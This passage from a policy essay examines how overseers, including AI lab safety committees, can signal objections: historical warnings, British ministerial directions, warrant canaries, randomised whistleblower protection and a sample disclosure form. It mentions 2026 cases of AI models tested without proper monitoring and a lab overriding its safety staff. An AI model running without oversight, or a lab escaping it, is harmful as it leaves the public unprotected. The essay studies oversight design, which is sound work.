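| EY, at Super Micro (2024) | A client's fees | It could not rely on what management told it | Company-appointed investigators, the SEC, prosecutors | Charges against a board member after 17 months | Partly. Neither company investigation found false accounts |
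| Tom Perkins, at HP (2006) | A board seat he could afford to lose | Only that he had resigned | The SEC | Under four months | Partly. The scandal was mainly about methods that his recorded objections did not mention |
| Akin Gump, at TV Azteca (2003) | A client's fees | A newspaper's account of the dispute | The company, the SEC | About two weeks after the press report | Yes |
| Senators Wyden and Udall (2011) | Little | A secret reading of a law would anger people | Colleagues with access to the secret | Two years, through a leak | Yes, about the secret reading |
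| AstraZeneca trial's monitoring board (2021) | Criticism for overstepping its role | The company may have used outdated figures | The company, government scientists | Three days | Yes, about the figure |
| OpenAI's board (2023) | Three of the four directors' seats | The chief executive was "not consistently candid" | A law firm hired by the new board | Four months for a summary, over two years for testimony | Disputed |
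| Jacob Coxon, at Anthropic (2026) | His job | AI companies were gambling with people's lives | Colleagues, on what staff believed | Senior colleagues soon agreed in public | Unknown |
| OpenAI researchers, on GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | Nothing known | The model "didn't quite meet the bar" | OpenAI | Under two months | Some support, from OpenAI's own tests |
| METR, on Anthropic's risk reports (2025–26) | Nothing so far | Whether it agreed, and whether the redactions were justified | Anthropic and its staff | During the reviews | Anthropic corrected parts of its first report |

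The table can't show how reliable such warnings are in general. Several of these cases became famous because events supported the warning, and a false alarm that everyone ignored would have left few records.

Some disputes may have ended sooner than others because a document could settle them. The best-supported warnings concerned questions of this kind, such as a vaccine figure, the ownership of a company or a legal interpretation. EY and OpenAI's directors complained that they could not trust management, and people still disagree about both cases. A safety committee may well have the same complaint, and it should expect a long argument if it raises it.

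A large sacrifice did not make a warning easier to check. Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million of shares by refusing to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, according to AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers. The senators and the vaccine board gave up much less but pointed to something more definite.

### What a rule adds and what it costs

A rule helps most with overseers who would rather say nothing, such as lawyers, who almost never report a client when they have the choice. A rule also makes cases comparable. Researchers could study thousands of auditor changes only because companies had reported them on the same form, and nobody can study departures from AI safety teams that way.

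Small differences in a required form can greatly affect what companies disclose. In Lei and colleagues' data, about 18% of auditor changes came with a disclosed problem, while Eckstein and Granov found a stated disagreement in only 0.1% of resignations by directors and executives. The comparison exaggerates the gap, because the first figure includes weak internal controls and the second includes executives whom the rule does not cover. But part of the gap probably exists because only the auditor rule requires companies to say so when there was no disagreement.

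The usual objection to required forms is that people fill them with stock phrases or avoid triggering them, as HP did when it classed Perkins's dispute as personal. Much of this happens because the company under scrutiny fills in the form. Letting the overseer fill it in should help, but British auditors wrote their own resignation letters in the 1990s and still rarely mentioned a problem.

A precise form can also reveal the secret. If a lab has one unreleased model and its committee must tick a box marked "biological weapons", readers learn roughly what the model can do. Discretion lets the committee choose vaguer words, or say nothing if even a hint would be dangerous. But discretion doesn't guarantee secrecy. An outside critic came close to guessing the phone records programme within days of Wyden's speech.

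Discretion also suits cases nobody foresaw. No rule required a warning about a secret interpretation of a surveillance law, or about a press release with an old efficacy figure. But when speaking is optional, listeners have to ask why this person spoke now. OpenAI's staff could suspect a power struggle in 2023, and readers of a researcher's resignation letter can suspect a better job offer. A duty to speak removes some of that suspicion, because the overseer must speak whatever their motives.

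A rule can set when an overseer must speak and still leave the explanation to the overseer. A long-standing British government procedure works roughly this way.

### Ministerial directions

The top official in a British government department, usually called the permanent secretary, is also its accounting officer and answers personally to Parliament for its spending. HM Treasury's *Managing Public Money* sets four standards against which accounting officers must judge a proposal:

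- **Regularity:** the spending has legal, parliamentary and Treasury authority.
- **Propriety:** it meets high standards of public conduct.
- **Value for money:** it compares well with the alternatives, including doing nothing.
- **Feasibility:** the department can carry it out accurately and on time with the resources it has.

If a proposal fails a standard, the official first tries to change the proposal. If that doesn't work and the minister still wants to go ahead, the official must ask for a written instruction, known as a ministerial direction. The request has no set format, but it must name the standard the proposal fails. Once the minister gives the direction, the official carries it out "without further ado" and promptly sends the papers to the Treasury, two parliamentary committees, and the head of the National Audit Office (NAO), Parliament's spending watchdog.

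Officials can therefore object on the record and keep their jobs, while the minister takes responsibility for the decision. Peter Riddell, then head of the Institute for Government, a think tank, told Civil Service World that the permanent secretary wants "protection" when appearing before a committee. That protection also appeals to officials who are merely nervous, so a request is not always a sign of deep concern. Officials hesitate to ask for a direction because it means a long argument with their own minister.

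The procedure probably has most of its effect before anyone uses it. Durrant (2021), in *The increase in ministerial directions should not become a habit*, writes that ministers normally choose another option when officials warn them, and that they gave fewer than three directions a year on average in the decade before 2020. In 2020 they gave 19, 14 of them related to the pandemic. Durrant thought each one risked "getting lost in the noise", even though an increase was almost inevitable when ministers had to spend money quickly. He adds that a direction does not show that the policy was wrong. In 2008, the chancellor directed officials to guarantee British savings in Icelandic banks, which Durrant considers the right political decision despite its poor value for the Treasury.

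Under HM Treasury's *Spending in a Crisis*, a direction must specify the spending it covers, so a minister cannot use one to exempt a whole department from the standards. But the Treasury may also tell officials in many departments that they will probably need directions, for example when a crisis takes spending over the agreed limits late in the financial year. Requests made on that advice are weak evidence of any one official's judgment.

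A recent example shows how much such a letter can convey. In February 2026, the prime minister asked Catherine Little, the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary, to approve a severance payment for the departing head of the civil service, Chris Wormald. In *Letter from Cat Little CB* (2026), she wrote that the payment was regular and feasible. She asked for a direction on propriety because, by precedent, the prime minister authorises such payments to avoid a conflict of interest. She also wrote that she could not reach a conclusion on value for money in the time available. According to the Cabinet Office's *Cabinet Secretary ministerial direction* (2026), her request and the prime minister's reply were published the same day.

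The letter doesn't state the payment amount, but a reader can tell that Little was following precedent on one standard and lacked information on another. An AI safety committee could usefully distinguish in the same way between "we think this is dangerous" and "we have not had time to find out".

According to its online list, *Ministerial Directions*, the government has presumed since 2011 that it will publish directions unless a matter must stay confidential. When a direction is confidential, the official still sends the papers to the committees and the auditor, and must tell them when the need for secrecy is likely to end. The public gets much less information. When asked in February 2026 whether ministers had issued any confidential directions since July 2024, Murray replied for the Treasury that it does not publish such information (*Ministerial Powers*, 2026). An empty list could therefore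 mean either that no official objected or that every objection was secret. Publishing the number of confidential directions each year would remove much of this doubt at little risk.

The procedure also depends on officials being willing to use it. According to *Ministerial Directions – Examples*, officials repeatedly expressed concerns about Kids Company, a children's charity, but the government kept funding it. Briefings to ministers from six different years between 2002 and 2015 show that officials accepted the charity's claim that it would go insolvent without government grants. They were right to insist on a direction, but did so only before one last grant, when most of the money had already been paid out. The charity collapsed soon afterwards.

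At an AI lab, the equivalent would be a written order from the chief executive to release a model over the safety team's objection, with a copy to an outside authority. This would suit a team that can only advise. A committee that can halt a release, like OpenAI's, would not need to ask for an order, though it might still need a way to tell outsiders that it had been ignored.

### Warrant canaries

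An overseer that is not allowed to announce a problem can instead state regularly that there isn't one, and stop when one arises. Some internet companies do this with a warrant canary, which EFF, a digital rights group, describes as a regular statement that the company has received no secret legal demand of a kind it would be forbidden to disclose. If such a demand arrives, the company stops publishing the statement.

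The legal theory behind warrant canaries is that a government can order a company to keep quiet but cannot make it publish a lie. EFF knew of no American court that had upheld compelled false speech, but at the time no court had ruled on canaries. The security researcher Moxie Marlinspike wrote in 2014 that every lawyer he had spoken to expected removing a canary to have the same legal consequences as announcing the order. Australia bans canaries for certain warrants by making it illegal to disclose even that no such warrant exists.

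Pinterest's canary worked about as well as a canary can. From 2013, the company's quarterly reports listed "National Security: 0". In 2015, it switched to "0–249" and began reporting every six months. American law lets companies that have received national security demands report them in bands of 250, starting at zero. A company with none could have kept reporting zero, so readers had good reason to think that Pinterest had received at least one demand.

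Most canaries were harder to interpret. EFF and its partners ran a website, Canary Watch, whose list grew from 11 canaries to almost 70 in a year. When EFF closed the site in 2016, it reported that companies updated their canaries late or not at all, changed the wording slightly, moved them to another address, or took them down and later restored them unchanged. This caused "numerous false alarms". Suppose 70 companies each update a canary four times a year and carelessly miss 3% of those updates, which makes about eight false alarms a year. If secret orders caused two more missed updates that year, about four out of five of the total would be false alarms.

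A fixed date and identical wording would prevent many of these mistakes. But a canary is useful to a safety committee only in narrow circumstances. If the lab has agreed to let the committee signal a problem, a direct statement is clearer. If the secret is classified and the government has not agreed, deliberately stopping a regular statement could count as disclosing the secret.

### Why noise can protect an informant

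A committee often depends on employees to report problems, and those employees may fear their managers. In *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, Chassang and Padró i Miquel (2019) study a principal who relies on a monitor's messages to decide when to intervene against a misbehaving agent. The agent can threaten to retaliate against the monitor if the principal intervenes. In a lab, the principal could be a regulator, the monitor a safety researcher and the agent an executive.

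A simplified version with invented numbers shows how the threat works. An investigation lowers a guilty executive's payoff by 100, and retaliating harshly enough to frighten the researcher lowers it by another 50. The executive can see whether investigators arrive, but not whether the researcher complained.

Suppose first that the regulator investigates every complaint and nothing else. The executive threatens to retaliate if investigators arrive, so the researcher stays quiet. No investigators arrive, and the executive never has to carry out the threat. The executive therefore loses nothing by silencing the researcher, but would have lost 100 if the complaint had gone through.

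Now suppose the regulator investigates 50% of the time after a complaint and 40% of the time without one. An executive who has silenced the researcher still faces a 40% chance of an investigation, and must then retaliate as threatened. The expected loss is 40% of 150, or 60. If the executive makes no threat and the researcher complains, the expected loss is 50% of 100, or 50. The executive is now better off making no threat, and the regulator hears the complaint.

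If the regulator then started investigating every complaint, while keeping up the other 40% of visits, the executive would lose 100 if someone complained and only 60 if no one did, so the threats would return. The paper's main result is that a principal who responds too eagerly to reports stops receiving them. The drawback of preventing the threats is that the regulator must ignore some true complaints and investigate many innocent people.

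Workplace surveys use a related method called hard garbling, in which a computer randomly records some "no" answers as complaints. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 workers report harassment and the computer changes 20% of the other 950 answers to complaints. The employer sees 240 complaints, of which 50, or 21%, are genuine, so a manager can't tell who complained. Anyone who knows the 20% rate can still calculate the original 50.

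In *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues tested hard garbling in telephone surveys of workers at a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer. Under direct questioning, 1.5% reported physical harassment and 1.8% sexual harassment. Hard garbling raised those rates by 290% and 271%, to roughly 6% and 7%. Reports of threatening behaviour rose by 45%, from 9.9% to about 14%. The smaller rise may mean workers were already less afraid to report threats.

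*Secure Survey Design in Organizations*, by Chassang and Zehnder, reports laboratory experiments in which hard garbling also worked better than direct questions. In randomised response, an older technique, participants are told to give a false answer at random. Theory predicts that this won't help, because frightened people can ignore the instruction, but it worked better than expected. The experiments also produced some false accusations, which garbling does not remove.

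For AI labs, random noise belongs in investigations and internal surveys. A regulator could visit labs at random as well as after complaints, so that a visit would not expose whoever complained. Random false alarms in a safety committee's public notices would only make the notices less believable.

### An illustrative notice for a safety committee

The sample notice below uses invented entries and is written for the five-member committee that found its company's model could help make a pathogen. The committee would publish a notice on the first working day of every quarter, even if it had nothing to report. It would also publish one within four business days whenever a majority objected to a release and management refused to change its plans.

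| Field | Permitted entries | Illustrative entry |
|---|---|---|
| Category | Dangerous capability; control and monitoring; security; unreliable information from management; none | Dangerous capability |
| Severity | 1: fix in the course of normal work; 2: fix before release; 3: stop using the model now | 2 |
| Vote | Numbers for, against and abstaining | 4 for, 1 against |
| Who has seen the evidence | Bodies that have agreed to confirm it | The committee, one outside evaluator, the state attorney general's office |
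| Company's reply | Agrees, disagrees or no reply, plus up to 50 words | Disagrees: "Our safeguards are adequate and we will release on schedule" |
| Next statement | A date within 30 days | 14 days from today |

The categories are broad enough to hide the pathogen, since "dangerous capability" could equally refer to hacking. The form also lists who has seen the evidence, so journalists and legislators know whom to ask. The attorney general's office, for example, could confirm that it had received the file without describing it.

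The committee would send the company its entries a day before publication. The company could reply to the entries but not edit them, so it could not reclassify the dispute as HP did. The company would also have to waive its confidentiality terms for these six fields in advance. The waiver would have to be explicit because labs have written very broad terms before. According to Bullock and Arnold (2025), the agreements that OpenAI pressed on departing staff would have barred even criticism based on public facts.

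The severity scale lets the committee object without calling for the strongest possible response. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) models how heavy punishment can make accusations less informative. An offender who faces ruin has reason to limit the number of victims, so being a victim suggests that others were spared. But each victim wants to report only if others will too, so people's reports depend more on what they expect from others than on what happened to them. The model concerns crimes against several people and fits a committee only loosely. Still, members who think that any objection will wreck the company may likewise wait for someone else to object first.

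### Two tests of the notice

In November 2023, OpenAI's board would have given the category as "unreliable information from management" and the vote as four directors out of six. Readers would have learned little more from this than from "not consistently candid". The field for who had seen the evidence might have helped more, because the directors would have had to admit that hardly anyone outside the board had seen it, or show it to someone first. A promised date for the next statement might also have given staff a reason to wait before signing the letter against the board.

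However, the directors had kept their plans secret because they expected Altman to undermine them, and the company's right of reply would have given him a day's warning. The notice also could not have kept Microsoft or Murati on the directors' side. It would have been most useful months earlier, as a formal objection to the information the board was getting, a much less severe step than dismissing the chief executive.

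The notice would have added much more in 2026, when two OpenAI employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. If the safety committee had heard the concern and agreed with it, the category would have been "control and monitoring" and the severity probably 2. Going by the House Democrats' account, the company would have replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Outsiders would have known about the dispute months before the Hugging Face break-in, and at least one follow-up statement would have been due in between.

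This assumes that the warning reached the committee and that the trigger covers internal testing. The illustration's trigger covers only releases, so the committee could have waited for its quarterly notice. A better trigger would also cover any decision to continue a test over the committee's objection.

### How false alarms would weaken it

Suppose, as before, that 5% of committees face a serious problem, which is odds of 1 to 19. Required notices should reveal more of these cases than voluntary resignations do, so assume that 80% of committees with a serious problem publish an objection. If 1% of the other committees publish one, the likelihood ratio is 80. Multiplying the prior odds by 80 gives 80 to 19, so an objection raises the probability of a serious problem to about 81%.

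If 5% of committees without a serious problem object, perhaps because members want to protect themselves, the likelihood ratio falls to 16 and the probability of a serious problem to 46%. If 20% object, the ratio is 4 and the probability is 17%. Legislators who receive five false alarms for every true one will probably stop reading them, much as Durrant feared with the 19 directions of 2020.

Quarterly notices with nothing to report would keep their value much better than objections. In all three cases, the probability of a serious problem after such a notice is a little over 1%, because four out of five serious problems would have produced an objection. Objecting too often therefore mainly makes a committee's warnings less informative, and its "none" remains reassuring.

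The notices would also start to fill in a missing figure, how often safety committees object when little is wrong. Someone, preferably not the company, would later need to record whether the problem behind each objection had proved serious. If 15 of the first 20 had, the estimated share of objections that prove serious would be 75%, with a margin of error of about 19 points either way. With only a handful of leading labs, collecting 20 objections could take many years.

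### When no share price reacts

OpenAI has no listed shares, so researchers could not use an event study to measure how people interpret its committee's notices. They could check whether regulators asked for the evidence, whether the release was delayed and whether large customers paused their orders. These reactions take longer to appear than a change in share price and are harder to tie to one announcement. Comparing them with those at labs that published "none" in the same quarter would help a little.

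A falling share price also puts pressure on managers, but an unlisted lab would not face that pressure. At OpenAI in 2023, most of the immediate pressure came from employees and Microsoft, who both stood to lose money if the board prevailed. British departments have no share price either, and the pressure there comes from a parliamentary committee that can question the official in public. A lab's notice likewise needs a recipient with the power to demand an answer. For OpenAI, the obvious recipient is the California attorney general, whose office already meets quarterly with the company's senior staff.

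Anthropic has a share price, but a safety objection could raise it. Suppose investors think there is a 30% chance that safety concerns will delay a model, and that a delay would cut the company's value by 10%. The shares then trade about 3% below their value with a certain launch date. If investors expected any harm to fall on other people, a notice that the committee objects but the company will release on schedule could remove that discount and raise the shares by about 3%.
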